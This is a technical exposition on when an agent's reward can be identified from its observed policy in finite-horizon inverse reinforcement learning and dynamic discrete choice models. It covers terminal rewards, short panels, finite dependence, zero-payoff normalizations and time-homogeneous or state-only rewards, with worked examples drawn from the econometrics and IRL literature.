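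If the observer assumes a terminal reward that exceeds the true one, g(s), by d(s), the inferred running reward is f(s,a) + d(s) - γE[d(s') | s,a], where f is the true running reward. If f is time-homogeneous, every possible terminal reward comes with a time-homogeneous running reward that fits the policy perfectly, so requiring time-homogeneity cannot identify g. This is why Cao and colleagues include knowledge of g among the conditions of their theorem on recovering time-homogeneous rewards.

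Other restrictions on f can also provide information about g. If the observer knew that the A/B agent's running reward depended only on its current state, the two moves at t = 1 would have equal running rewards. The log odds of moving to B would then equal g(B) - g(A), so the observer could infer that this difference is 1.

### Records that stop before the agent does

Even when the agent has no terminal reward, the observer may face the same problem because the data end too early. Economists call such data a short panel. In *Nonstationary dynamic models with finite dependence*, Arcidiacono and Miller (2019) give the example of a researcher estimating a model of schooling, who may have to assume when people retire and what older workers value, although the data follow people only into their twenties or thirties.

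Suppose the agent makes T decisions but the observer sees only the first n. Those n policies also solve a problem with horizon n and terminal reward V_n, the soft value of the remaining decisions. The observer does not know V_n, so what holds for an unknown g also holds here, with n in place of T. In particular, the last observed running reward can absorb V_n. Chou, Ridder and Shi (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that when a record stops early, there are no data to separate the payoff in its last period from the expected payoffs afterwards.

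The terminal reward is a fixed part of what the agent wants, whereas V_n depends on where the record stops and on all the later rewards, transitions and choices. If the observer sets V_n to zero, the inferred rewards change with the length of the record.

In the example of the worker who makes three decisions, let γ = 1 and the terminal reward be zero, and suppose an observer knows the rewards for the jobs but not the reward for training. An observer who sees all three decisions correctly infers that the reward for training is zero. One who sees only the first two and sets V_2 to zero infers a reward of 1.38, and one who sees only the first and sets V_1 to zero infers 2.17. Both of these estimates add the later benefits of being trained to the immediate reward.

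Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, call this a "crippling limitation" of setting the final value to zero. They also measured how much information is missing, starting from a result by Magnac and Thesmar for a model with two periods. The result assumes that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks (here, γ and λ). If the observer also fixes the current payoff of one reference action and its value in the next period, in every state, then the choice probabilities determine the current payoffs of all the other actions. Fixing different numbers changes those payoffs but fits the choices equally well.

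Arcidiacono and Miller extend this to any number of periods. When the data cover the agent's whole horizon, fixing the payoff of one action in each state and period is enough. This works because, with the potential h_T known, the reference payoff at T-1 determines h_{T-1}, the one at T-2 then determines h_{T-2}, and so on back to the start.

In a short panel, h_n is unknown, so this procedure has no starting point. The running rewards have up to (n+1)|S| - 1 free dimensions, and fixing one payoff per state and period removes n|S| of them, leaving at most |S| - 1. Arcidiacono and Miller's bound is slightly tighter because it is one less than the number of states the agent can reach just after the last observed decision. The worker can reach two such states, so the observer lacks only one number, the value of being trained rather than untrained at that moment. It is 1.38 after two decisions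 and 2.17 after one, matching the errors above.

The observer can sometimes recover unknown terminal rewards by assuming that payoffs do not change over time. Arcidiacono and Miller show that two observed decisions are enough if a matrix built from the transition probabilities and the discount factor has rank |S| - 1. The worker's case does not meet this condition when γ = 1. An observer who sees two decisions and wrongly sets V_2 to zero infers a payoff of 1.38 for training at both, so checking that the payoff is constant does not reveal the error.

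With γ = 0.9, the case passes the test. The benefit of being trained after the second decision is still 1.38, but it is two steps away at t = 0 and one step away at t = 1, so the observer infers that the reward for training is 0.81 × 1.38 = 1.12 at t = 0 and 0.9 × 1.38 = 1.24 at t = 1. If the true reward for training is the same amount x at both steps, and D is the missing benefit, then x + 0.81D = 1.12 and x + 0.9D = 1.24. The solution, up to rounding, is D = 1.38 and x = 0. Arcidiacono and Miller point out that most models of working life assume far more stability than this, because they use the same payoff function in every period. Such models have many more restrictions than they need, so some of the restrictions can be tested.

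A variable that affects transitions without affecting payoffs can also help. Chou and colleagues give the example of a spouse's education in a model of whether someone works. Given the spouse's current income, education may have no effect on the person's payoff today, but it affects how that income is likely to grow. If so, differences in choices between people whose spouses have the same income but different education are evidence about the value of the future.

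Chou and colleagues instead assume a form for the missing value. They write V_n as a weighted sum of known functions of the state, such as powers of income, and estimate the weights together with the payoffs. Data from two periods can be enough, but only if the weights and payoff parameters together do not outnumber the states, which requires describing both V_n and the payoffs with fairly simple functions. They can test whether their equations have a unique solution. They acknowledge that they cannot test the assumed form of V_n, and they examine how much the estimates worsen if it is only approximately right.

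### Finite dependence

In some environments the observer does not need to know the value of the distant future, because it cancels out of the comparison between two actions. The starting point is something that Magnac and Thesmar showed the observer can always learn. Let K be the reference action, and compare two plans. In one, the agent takes action a now and K at the next step. In the other, it takes K both times. After that, the agent chooses freely in both plans. The difference in their value at state s is

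λ log(π_t(a|s)/π_t(K|s)) + γλ(E[log π_{t+1}(K|s') | s,a] - E[log π_{t+1}(K|s') | s,K]).

The formula follows from V_{t+1}(s') = Q_{t+1}(s',K) - λ log π_{t+1}(K|s'), which holds whether or not K is a good choice. The correction term compensates for committing the agent to K at the next step. The formula uses only the policy and the transition probabilities.

For the worker at t = 1, the difference is zero when the reference action is work while she is untrained and one of the two trained jobs once she is trained. This is correct, since training and then taking the job earns 0 + 2, and working twice earns 1 + 1. In general, though, the difference also includes whatever follows the second action, so it isolates the immediate payoffs only if the two plans lead to the same future.

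This happens if K removes the effect of earlier choices. The standard example is Rust's 1987 model of replacing bus engines. Once a manager installs a new engine, the condition of the old one no longer matters. Whether the manager keeps the engine today and replaces it tomorrow or replaces it on both days, the bus has a new engine on the third day, so all later values are equal and cancel.

In a small version of the problem, an engine is either new or worn. Keeping an engine leaves the manager with a worn one at the next decision, and replacing it leaves the manager with a new one. Keeping a new engine costs 0, keeping a worn one costs 1, and replacing either costs 2. The manager makes four decisions, with γ = λ = 1 and no terminal reward, but the observer sees only the first two and does not know when the manager will stop.

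| Engine | Probability of replacing at t = 0 | Probability of replacing at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| Worn | 0.424 | 0.416 |

For a worn engine at t = 0, the log odds of keeping it are 0.31. The engine will be worn at t = 1 if the manager keeps it and new if the manager replaces it. The correction is therefore log 0.416 - log 0.208 = 0.69, and the total is 1.00. For a new engine, the log odds are 1.31, the correction is the same, and the total is 2.00. These totals are exactly how much cheaper it is to keep each engine than to replace it. An observer who instead set V_2 to zero and read the payoffs from the choices at t = 1 would get 0.34 and 1.34, because the manager also considers the later benefits of a new engine.

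The general property is called finite dependence. Arcidiacono and Miller define two actions as having ρ-period dependence if each can be followed by a sequence of choices such that the state has the same distribution in both cases ρ + 1 periods later. The bus example has one-period dependence. The sequences need not be good plans or ones the agent ever follows, because the correction terms account for how they differ from the agent's actual choices.

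The sequences can even include impossible choices. Since V = Q(a) - λ log π(a) holds for every action a, the observer may average it over actions with any weights that sum to one, even if some are negative or greater than one. Arcidiacono and Miller use this in a model of job search. A person can stay at home or apply for a temporary job, and gains a unit of experience if the application succeeds. Suppose applications succeed with probability 0.5 today and 0.25 tomorrow. The observer compares two sequences. In the first, the person applies today and stays at home tomorrow. In the second, the person stays at home today, and tomorrow's choice puts a weight of 2 on applying and -1 on staying at home. This puts a weight of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 on gaining experience, the same as applying today.

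Researchers used to find such sequences by guessing and checking. Arcidiacono and Miller provide a procedure that determines, for a single agent and in a finite number of steps, whether such a sequence exists. It does this by checking whether certain systems of linear equations have solutions. The systems involve only the states the agent can reach within a few periods, so they can be small even when the model has many states.

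The method still requires knowing some payoffs. In the bus example, the two plans end with replacing a worn engine and replacing a new one, and the calculation works because both replacements cost 2. If replacing a worn engine cost 1 more, perhaps because it had less resale value, an observer who assumed equal costs would underestimate the advantage of keeping an engine by 1 in both states, and could not detect the error from the choices. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) make a similar point about the original model in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. Rust assumed that the replacement cost did not depend on mileage, but they note that it could if an old engine's resale price depends on its wear.

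Arcidiacono and Miller (2013) therefore say that finite dependence restores identification only under particular assumptions about payoffs in the last ρ observed periods, where the payoffs themselves remain undetermined. Earlier periods can use any reference action. In the bus model, the required assumption is a constant replacement cost, which is at least plausible. In the job-search model, the advantage of applying over staying at home must equal the chance of success times the effect of one more unit of experience on the payoff from staying at home, and it is hard to see why that would be true. If the researcher instead assumes that payoffs are stable and that staying at home always pays zero, the search model has more equations than unknowns.

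The published version, *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2020), adds that a short panel can be used to predict responses to temporary payoff changes even though it cannot determine the payoffs.

### Whether a zero payoff is only a convention

Applied researchers often set the payoff of one action to zero in every state and period and call this a normalization. The term implies that the choice is only a convention, like measuring height from sea level, and has no substantive effect.

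There is a good argument for this view. Arcidiacono and Miller prove that if you pick any action in each state and period and assign it any payoff, some reward in the equivalence class will have those payoffs. No record of choices in that environment could therefore contradict the assumption. In a single decision with no later consequences, only the differences between actions' payoffs matter, so setting one payoff to zero is harmless. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) also shows that some predictions do not depend on this assumption, such as how firms respond when a known amount is added to their profits.

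The difficulty is what happens to the other payoffs. Let W_t(s) be the expected total running reward from taking the reference action at every decision from time t onward, and suppose the observer knows g. Setting the reference payoffs to zero amounts to using the potential h_t = -W_t, so the inferred payoff of any other action a is

f_t(s,a) + γE[W_{t+1}(s') | s,a] - W_t(s).

This is the gain from taking a once and the reference action ever after, compared with taking the reference action throughout. It can be useful, but it is not the immediate payoff of a, or even the immediate difference between a and the reference action. For the worker with three decisions, if the references are ordinary work and one of the trained jobs, the inferred payoff of training is 1 at the first decision, 0 at the second and -1 at the last. Training actually always pays 1 less than work. By setting the pay of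 both jobs to zero, the observer has assumed that trained workers earn no more than untrained ones, so the benefits of training appear in the inferred payoff of training instead.

Models of firms have the same problem. A firm pays an entry cost when it enters a market and a fixed cost in each period when it is active, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that choices to enter and leave cannot separate the three. A potential equal to k for firms already in the market and zero for others raises the entry cost and the scrap value by k and lowers the fixed cost by (1-γ)k, without changing those choices. The firm has k more tied up while it is active, and the lower fixed cost compensates it for the delay in getting that money back. On a finite horizon, the terminal reward for still being in the market must also rise by k.

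With γ = 0.95 and invented costs, the effect of each common assumption is as follows.

| | Entry cost | Scrap value | Fixed cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 150 | 100 | 10 |
| Assuming a scrap value of zero | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Assuming a fixed cost of zero | 350 | 300 | 0 |

All three rows produce the same behaviour but imply very different entry costs. A subsidy of 20% of the entry cost would be worth 30 to a real entrant, but a researcher would estimate its value at 10 or 70, depending on the assumption. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found that published work most often set the scrap value to zero, while several papers set the fixed cost to zero instead. In their numerical examples, the resulting errors reversed the sign of some estimated effects.

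Evidence from outside the choice data suggests that the zeros are often wrong. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite Kalouptsidi's earlier work on shipping, where the prices of new ships directly measure entry costs and demolition prices directly measure scrap values. The scrap values varied dramatically with market conditions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also re-examined Scott's model of American farmland, which set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero because the literature offered little guidance. They used the resale price of land to measure its value to the owner, which cannot be inferred from a policy. With these prices, they tested Scott's zeros and rejected them. The test relies on assumptions about how land markets work, but it shows that the zeros were claims about farmers' costs that could be false.

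For this reason, Chou and colleagues avoid setting a payoff to zero in every period. They fix one action's payoff only in the first period of the data. This fixes h_0, which is harmless because h_0 changes the rewards at t = 0 equally for all actions in a state and there are no earlier decisions for it to affect. Fixing a payoff in any later period can do harm, because the agent's earlier choices depend on the value of arriving in each state.

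Setting one payoff to zero does not worsen the fit when the other payoffs are free to vary, so it is harmless if a researcher only wants to describe the observed choices. It becomes a substantive claim when someone interprets the remaining payoffs as actual costs or benefits. It can also conflict with other assumptions. For the worker, setting the payoff of the reference jobs to zero forces the payoff of training to fall from 1 to 0 to -1. If the observer also requires payoffs to stay the same over time, no reward fits her choices.

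## Rewards that stay the same over time or depend only on the state

An observer who knows that the untrained worker's terminal reward is zero can explain her three decisions with many pay schedules. In most of them, the pay for an activity changes from one decision to the next. If the pay for each activity stays the same across decisions, only one schedule fits, up to a constant added to every payment.

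To find it, the observer works backward as before and learns from her last decision that training pays 1 less than ordinary work. If training also pays 1 less one decision earlier, her choices there imply that being trained at t = 2, with one decision left, is worth 1.38 more than being untrained. She chooses the two trained jobs equally often, so they pay the same, and her soft value when trained is that pay plus 0.69 (log 2). When untrained, it is the pay for ordinary work plus 0.31 (log(1 + e^-1)). The trained jobs therefore pay 1.38 + 0.31 - 0.69 = 1 more than ordinary work. With these payments, the log odds of training at the first decision are 1.17, which matches her actual probability of 0.76. If the two had not matched, no constant pay schedule would have fitted her choices.

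### Bonuses that the agent cannot influence

Suppose that two time-homogeneous rewards f and f' have the same terminal reward and produce the same policy. They differ by the shaping terms of a time-indexed potential with h_T = 0, and this difference must now be the same at every step:

f'(s,a) - f(s,a) = h_t(s) - γE[h_{t+1}(s') | s,a] for t = 0, ..., T-1.

Let d_t = h_t - h_{t+1}. Subtracting the equation for t+1 from the equation for t gives

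d_t(s) = γE[d_{t+1}(s') | s,a] for every state, every action and t = 0, ..., T-2.

At the last step h_T is zero, so d_{T-1} = h_{T-1} and f'(s,a) - f(s,a) = d_{T-1}(s). The two rewards can therefore differ only by a function of the state. Conversely, if some functions d_0, ..., d_{T-1} satisfy these equations, then adding d_{T-1}(s) to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with the potential h_t = d_t + ... + d_{T-1}, so it leaves the policy unchanged.

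Call the bonus u(s). Then d_{T-2}(s) is the discounted bonus that the agent can expect one step later, and the equation requires it to be the same for every action. The equation for the time step before requires the same of the bonus two steps later, and so on. The observer therefore cannot detect a bonus exactly when the agent cannot influence, from any state, the bonus it can expect 1, 2, ..., T-1 steps later. A constant bonus always meets this condition, so the observer can at best recover the reward up to a constant.

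In the A/B example with two decisions, the agent can move to either state, so a bonus that leaves the policy unchanged must satisfy u(A) = u(B), and the reward is determined up to an additive constant. When the running reward could change over time, the same policy and known terminal reward left four free values.

The test depends on the transition probabilities and the horizon but not the policy, so an observer can apply it before watching the agent. The discount factor does not matter either, unless it is zero. A longer horizon adds equations, but only up to a point. With one decision, every bonus is invisible, so the set of invisible bonuses has |S| dimensions. Each further decision applies the same requirement to the expected bonuses from the previous round, so if one extra decision does not shrink the set, no later one will. The set always contains the constants, so it can shrink at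 most |S| - 1 times. For an observer who knows the policy in every state at every time, a horizon longer than |S| therefore reveals nothing more about the reward.

Assuming that the reward is the same at every step narrows it down more on a finite horizon than on an infinite one. On an infinite horizon, the policy is also the same at every step, and the assumption still leaves one value per state undetermined. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) makes this point about economic models. As a deadline approaches, the value of the future changes but current payoffs don't, so changes in the agent's choices are evidence about how much it values the future.

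All of this requires a known terminal reward. If the observer does not know it, h_T = g' - g need not be zero, and the difference between two time-homogeneous rewards becomes

f'(s,a) - f(s,a) = d_{T-1}(s) + h_T(s) - γE[h_T(s') | s,a].

The last two terms are shaping by a static potential, the same ambiguity as on an infinite horizon.

### Preferences over paths and over single steps

The d_t test assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state at every time. An observer learns less from an agent that always starts in the same state. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) examines when such an agent's behaviour is still enough to recover a time-homogeneous reward, assuming the terminal reward is zero.

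They call two rewards trajectory equivalent if their discounted totals differ by the same constant on every possible path from a given starting state, and state-action equivalent if the rewards differ by the same constant for every state and action. An environment is weakly identifiable if rewards that produce the same behaviour are always trajectory equivalent, and strongly identifiable if they are always state-action equivalent. With weak identifiability, the observer can recover the agent's preferences between whole paths. With strong identifiability, the observer can also tell which steps of a path the agent likes.

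Kim and colleagues prove that every deterministic environment with a single starting state is weakly identifiable. This agrees with the earlier result that shaping terms with h_T = 0 add up to h_0(s_0) along a deterministic path, which is the same for every path from s_0.

Random environments can fail even this weaker condition. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is equally likely to be any state, whatever the agent does. The reward is c + 10 in one state and c in all the others. The agent cannot make the better state more likely, so it chooses its actions uniformly, just as it would if the reward were c everywhere. But some possible paths visit the better state more often than others, so switching between the two rewards changes their totals by different amounts. The example also refutes a formula that Kim and colleagues describe as a common misconception. The formula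 makes a path's probability in a random environment proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its reward, which would make paths through the better state more likely.

Recovering the rewards for single steps from the totals of whole paths is a problem in linear algebra. Suppose that the A/B agent starts in A and makes two decisions with γ = 1, and write f(AB) for the reward for moving from A to B. It has four possible paths, with totals

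2f(AA), f(AA) + f(AB), f(AB) + f(BA) and f(AB) + f(BB).

If the observer knows these totals up to a common constant, the four equations determine all four rewards up to a constant. In general, with γ = 1 and one starting state, Kim and colleagues build a matrix that counts how often each path uses each state-action pair. A weakly identifiable environment is strongly identifiable exactly when this matrix has rank |S||A|.

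The number of paths can grow exponentially with the horizon, so they also look for a condition that does not require listing every path. They draw a domain graph, with one vertex for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. The graph is coverable if there is a starting pair and a number T_0 such that the agent can reach every pair from that start in exactly T_0 steps. In a weakly identifiable environment with a coverable graph, 2T_0 + 1 decisions are enough for strong identifiability.

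If the graph is also strongly connected, meaning that the agent can get from any pair to any other, coverability is necessary too, and no horizon is long enough without it. In such graphs, coverability is the same as aperiodicity, which means that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the agent where it is creates a cycle of length 1 and so makes the graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists to let a mouse stay still in a maze if they want to infer its preferences from its route.

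### Counting visits to each state

Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random environments and to any known terminal reward. They use two conditions on an agent that starts in a known state s_0.

An environment has full access at horizon T if the agent can be in any state at its last decision. The observer then sees the last policy in every state and can write

f(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π_{T-1}(a|s) - γE[g(s') | s,a],

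where v(s) = V_{T-1}(s). Only the |S| values v(s) are still unknown.

The earlier decisions supply equations for them. The relation V_t(s) = f(s,a) - λ log π_t(a|s) + γE[V_{t+1}(s') | s,a] holds for every action, including actions that the agent rarely takes. The observer can therefore pick any sequence of actions a_0, ..., a_{T-1} and apply the relation repeatedly from s_0 onward. Substituting the formula for f gives

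V_0(s_0) = Σ_s n(s)v(s) + G(a_0, ..., a_{T-1}).

Here n(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s over T decisions if the agent follows the sequence, and G depends only on things the observer knows. Every sequence gives an equation with the same unknown left side.

Full action-rank means that the visit vectors for different sequences span all |S| dimensions. The equations then determine v once V_0(s_0) is fixed. Changing V_0(s_0) adds the same amount to every v(s), and therefore a constant to f, because the discounted visits have the same total for every sequence. Cao and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 4 that full access and full action-rank together determine the reward up to a constant, provided some time-homogeneous reward fits.

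The theorem's converse is that, with full access but without full action-rank, the observer cannot determine the reward. In a random environment, the converse requires a broad reading of "action", which Cao and colleagues give in a footnote, that includes rules prescribing a different move in each state. Suppose chance puts the agent in state X or state Y with equal probability. From X, going left leads to C and going right leads to D. From Y, going left leads to D and going right leads to C. If the agent must commit to left or right in advance, it reaches C half the time either way. If it can choose after seeing its state, it can always reach C, and its policy will show whether it prefers C to D.

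Cao and colleagues illustrate their theorem with three states. From A the agent can move to B or C, from B it always moves to A, and from C it always moves to B. It starts in A and makes seven decisions, with γ = 1. The table shows the visits for three of its possible paths.

| States at t = 0, ..., 6 | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
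| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The determinant of this matrix is 3(0 - 3) - 2(0 - 4) + 2(9 - 12) = -7. Since this is not zero, the rank is three and the environment has full action-rank. Two of these paths end in A, one ends in B, and the path A, B, A, C, B, A, C ends in C, so the environment also has full access. Seven decisions are therefore enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

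Four decisions are not enough. The possible paths are then A, B, A, B; A, B, A, C; and A, C, B, A. They end in different states, so there is full access, but each visits A exactly twice. An agent that earns 1 for every visit to A, and nothing else, therefore has no preference among the paths. If it has two actions in every state, it chooses each with probability 1/2, as would an agent that earns nothing.

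With a fifth decision, the observer can tell these two agents apart, because the path A, B, A, B, A visits A three times and every other path visits it twice. With λ = 1 and a terminal reward of zero, the agent that likes A moves to B with probability 0.65 at t = 0 and with probability 0.73 at t = 2 if it is back in A. The visit vectors for five decisions are (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2). Their determinant is 5, so the observer can recover every reward up to a constant. If the observer could also see what the agent does when it starts in B or C, three decisions would be enough, which matches the limit of |S| for an observer who sees everything.

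Cao and colleagues' Corollary 1 gives horizons guaranteed to work in deterministic environments with γ above zero. Let d be the largest number of moves needed to reach any state from the starting state.

- If the agent can stay in the starting state, any horizon of at least d + 1 is enough.
- If the starting state lies on two cycles whose lengths R and R' have no common factor greater than 1, any horizon of at least d + RR' is enough.

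The proof takes the shortest path to each state and adds laps around the cycles at the start until all the paths have the same length. The paths' visit vectors still span all the dimensions.

The A/B agent can stay where it is or reach the other state in one move, so the corollary requires two decisions, the exact minimum. In the three-state example, the cycles have lengths 2 and 3, so the corollary requires 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 decisions, two more than necessary. The covering condition is looser in both cases. T_0 is 2 for the A/B agent and 5 in the three-state example, so the condition guarantees success after 5 and 11 decisions, respectively.

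In random environments, Cao and colleagues get the same bounds if, from each state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states. The observer can then combine the equations for these actions to isolate the value of each next state, as if the agent could choose that state.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, studied a five-by-five grid in which a move up, down, left or right succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays in place. In the middle of the grid there are five possible next cells and only four actions, so the condition fails. Yet with 15 decisions the environment was strongly identifiable from every starting cell. It is also an example of the random but identifiable environments that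 Kim and colleagues had left as an open question. (*Learning True Objectives* checks the rank without listing the sequences of actions, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.)

### Environments where the ambiguity remains

An agent that must move to an adjacent square of a checkerboard at every step alternates between black and white squares whatever it does. Adding a bonus to every black square does not change its policy, because the agent cannot change when it visits black squares. An observer can compare the rewards of two squares of the same color, but cannot tell whether the agent prefers black squares to white ones, however long the observer waits.

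One cell where the agent can stay put removes this ambiguity, since the agent can then shift from being on black squares at even times to being on them at odd times. A wall has the same effect if an agent that walks into it stays where it is. Shehab and colleagues found that their grid lost strong identifiability when they removed the chance of staying in place.

Cao and colleagues use the general form of this example to prove their Theorem 3, that the reward can be recovered from a given starting state only if the environment has full access at the current horizon or a later one. In a periodic environment, there is no time step at which every state is reachable, however long the agent continues.

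Their proof also covers a starting state to which the agent can never return. If the agent must leave that state at once, it collects any bonus there exactly once, whatever it does. Similarly, in one of Shehab and colleagues' grids, a wall forces an agent that starts in the bottom left corner to walk up the left-hand column before it can reach the rest of the grid. The agent has to pass through every cell in that column, so the rewards there can change without affecting its policy.

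However, being unable to return to a state is not enough to cause this problem. The worker can never become untrained again, but she can choose how long to stay untrained, so a bonus for being untrained would affect when she trains.

In the most severe case, all actions within each state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so the observer cannot detect any bonus. The observer learns how the rewards for actions compare within each state but nothing about how the states compare. The policy is also the same at every step, so watching several decisions gives no more information than watching one. Kim and colleagues' uniform environment is an example.

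More knowledge about the reward can resolve these ambiguities. Shehab and colleagues returned to the grid with the wall and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. The observer knew the landmarks' locations but not the weights. In all four arrangements they tried, the environment became strongly identifiable, because no combination of the two distances changes the reward only along the walled column. In three of them, even the constant was determined. A constant can stay ambiguous only if some combination of the distances is the same in every cell, which happens when the landmarks are in opposite corners of the grid and the two distances always add up to eight moves.

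### Testing whether the reward is constant

Unlike a reward that may change at every step, a time-homogeneous reward cannot explain every policy. It has |S||A| entries, and at least one degree of freedom among them has no effect on the policy, so the set of policies it can explain has at most |S||A| - 1 dimensions. The set of all policies has T|S|(|A| - 1) dimensions, which is more whenever the agent has at least two decisions and two actions. In the A/B example, the explainable policies have at most 3 dimensions, while the set of all policies has 4 with two decisions and 40 with twenty.

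With two decisions, a time-homogeneous reward restricts the A/B agent's policy in only one way. The log odds of moving to B may change between t = 0 and t = 1, but they must change by the same amount in both states, because moving to B leads to the same future from either one. Suppose an agent chooses evenly in both states at t = 1, but at t = 0 moves to B with probability 0.73 from A and 0.5 from B. No time-homogeneous reward explains this policy. *Learning True Objectives* shows that, in general, a policy fits some time-homogeneous reward exactly when a particular system of linear equations, with the logarithms of the choice probabilities on one side, has a solution.

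The observer can run this test without knowing the terminal reward, but cannot use it to check an assumed one, because if a constant reward fits the policy with one terminal reward, then for any other terminal reward there is also a constant reward that fits. Shehab and colleagues state this as part of a lemma in their 2025 work on time-varying rewards, but their printed proof changes only the last reward, so the result is no longer constant. Shaping with a static potential, as in the earlier examples of wrongly assumed terminal rewards, fixes the proof.

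A policy can pass the test even if the true reward changes over time. One of the rewards that fit the A/B agent's policy gives 1 for moving to B at t = 0 and nothing at t = 1. If that were the true reward, an observer who assumed a constant reward would find one that fits perfectly and wrongly conclude that the agent receives 1 for each step it begins in B. Abbring and Daljord warn about such cases in general. When a false restriction fits the data, the mistake can't be detected from the data, so the restriction has to be justified on other grounds.

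The test also becomes weak when the observer has to estimate the policy. Shehab and colleagues simulated agents that made 50 decisions in a five-by-five grid while their rewards changed at five random times. They then looked for the reward that changed the fewest times while remaining consistent with the estimated policy, allowing for sampling error. The table shows averages over ten reward functions.

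| Recorded trajectories | Changes found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The method never found more changes in the reward than there were. With little data, the allowance for error is so wide that an almost constant reward fits, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the reward is constant. The agents' environment had 25 cells and 50 time steps, and the observer had to estimate a separate set of probabilities for each combination of cell and time step.

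### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another common assumption is that the running reward f_t(s) depends on the state but not on the action, though it may change over time. Cao and colleagues analyse this case on an infinite horizon and note that the same method works for a finite horizon with time-varying rewards.

The inversion formula becomes

f_t(s) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) - γE[v_{t+1}(s') | s,a].

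Since the left side does not depend on the action, subtracting the formula for a reference action b from the formula for a removes both f_t(s) and v_t(s):

λ log(π_t(a|s)/π_t(b|s)) = γ(E[v_{t+1}(s') | s,a] - E[v_{t+1}(s') | s,b]).

The agent's preferences between actions now depend only on the expected value of the next state. The observer can solve these equations for v_{t+1} separately at each time step, without working backward. The solution is unique up to adding any function k for which, in each state, E[k(s') | s,a] is the same for every action. These functions form the common kernel of the differences between the actions' transition matrices.

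If the kernel contains only the constants, the observer learns the shape of v_1, ..., v_T. The last of these is the terminal reward g. A state-only agent can have no other reason to prefer one action at its last decision, so its choices there reveal how it ranks the final states. The observer then gets the shape of each running reward from t = 1 onward by subtracting the future from v_t:

f_t(s) = v_t(s) - λ log Σ_a exp(γE[v_{t+1}(s') | s,a]/λ).

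The reward at t = 0, by contrast, can be any function of the state. It enters only through v_0, which appears in none of the equations because the agent makes no decision that affects where it starts. If the terminal reward is unknown, the free dimensions are |S| for the reward at t = 0 and one constant for each of the T later rewards, including g, for a total of |S| + T. When the running reward can also depend on the action, it alone can have as many as (T+1)|S| - 1 free dimensions.

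The original A/B agent, for instance, chooses evenly at t = 1, so g(A) = g(B). At t = 0 its log odds of moving to B are 1, so the reward for being in B at t = 1 is 1 higher than for being in A. The observer cannot tell whether the agent also gets a reward for starting in B. If the reward is also time-homogeneous, it must be the same at t = 0 as at t = 1, so the reward for starting in B is also 1 higher than for starting in A. The observer then knows both the running reward and the terminal reward up to constants, whereas assuming only that the reward is time-homogeneous would not have constrained g at all.

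Cao and colleagues also give a way to check the kernel by looking at the possible moves. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from a common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In a deterministic environment, or a random one with enough different actions, the kernel contains only the constants if and only if all the states are linked. The random case needs this condition on actions because, with a single action, all the states may be linked but the agent has no choices from which to infer its reward. Cao and colleagues note that an earlier result by Fu and co-authors was imprecise about the role of actions.

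The three-state example shows that the two assumptions give different information. If the reward depends only on the state but can change at every step, the observer can compare the soft values of B and C from t = 1 onward, because the agent chooses between them in A. But the observer cannot compare either with the soft value of A before the end, even if the terminal reward is known, because no state offers a choice between A and another state. Comparing the running rewards in B and C would also require comparing the soft values of A and B, because B leads to A and C leads to B. Before the last decision, the observer therefore cannot compare the running rewards of any two states, whatever the horizon. With a known terminal reward, time-homogeneity solves this problem because visits to A at different times earn the same amount, and with five or more decisions the agent can influence how many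 such visits it makes.

On the checkerboard, squares of the same colour are linked to one another, but no black square is linked to a white one. This separation matters less when rewards can change over time. If the agent always starts on the same square, all the squares it could be on at a given time have the same colour, so the observer can compare them. For times after t = 0, only a constant for each time step remains unknown.

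A state-only reward cannot directly penalize an action, and assuming that the reward is state-only can distort the inferred motives. In the untrained state, the worker earns 1 less when she trains than when she works, so her true reward is not state-only. But if the observer does not know her terminal reward, a state-only reward fits her choices perfectly. It pays 1 at each step she begins untrained and 2 at each step she begins trained, with a terminal penalty of 1 if she ends the episode trained. Every path has the same total as under her true reward, because the 1 she loses by training is subtracted at the end of the episode instead of when she trains. An observer who assumed a state-only reward would conclude that she dislikes finishing as a trained worker, when she actually gave up a step's pay to train.

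If the observer knew that her terminal reward was zero, her last decision alone would rule out a state-only reward. With a state-only reward and no terminal reward, she would choose each action with equal probability at the last step, but she trains with probability 0.27.

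## Episodes that end in a terminal state

The agents so far have all made exactly T decisions, so a constant bonus per step could not affect their choices. But many episodes have no fixed length. A chess game ends at checkmate, a walking robot's test ends when it falls over, and a chatbot's answer ends when the model produces an end token. If an agent can influence when the episode ends, it can influence how many bonuses it collects, so the bonus can affect its choices.

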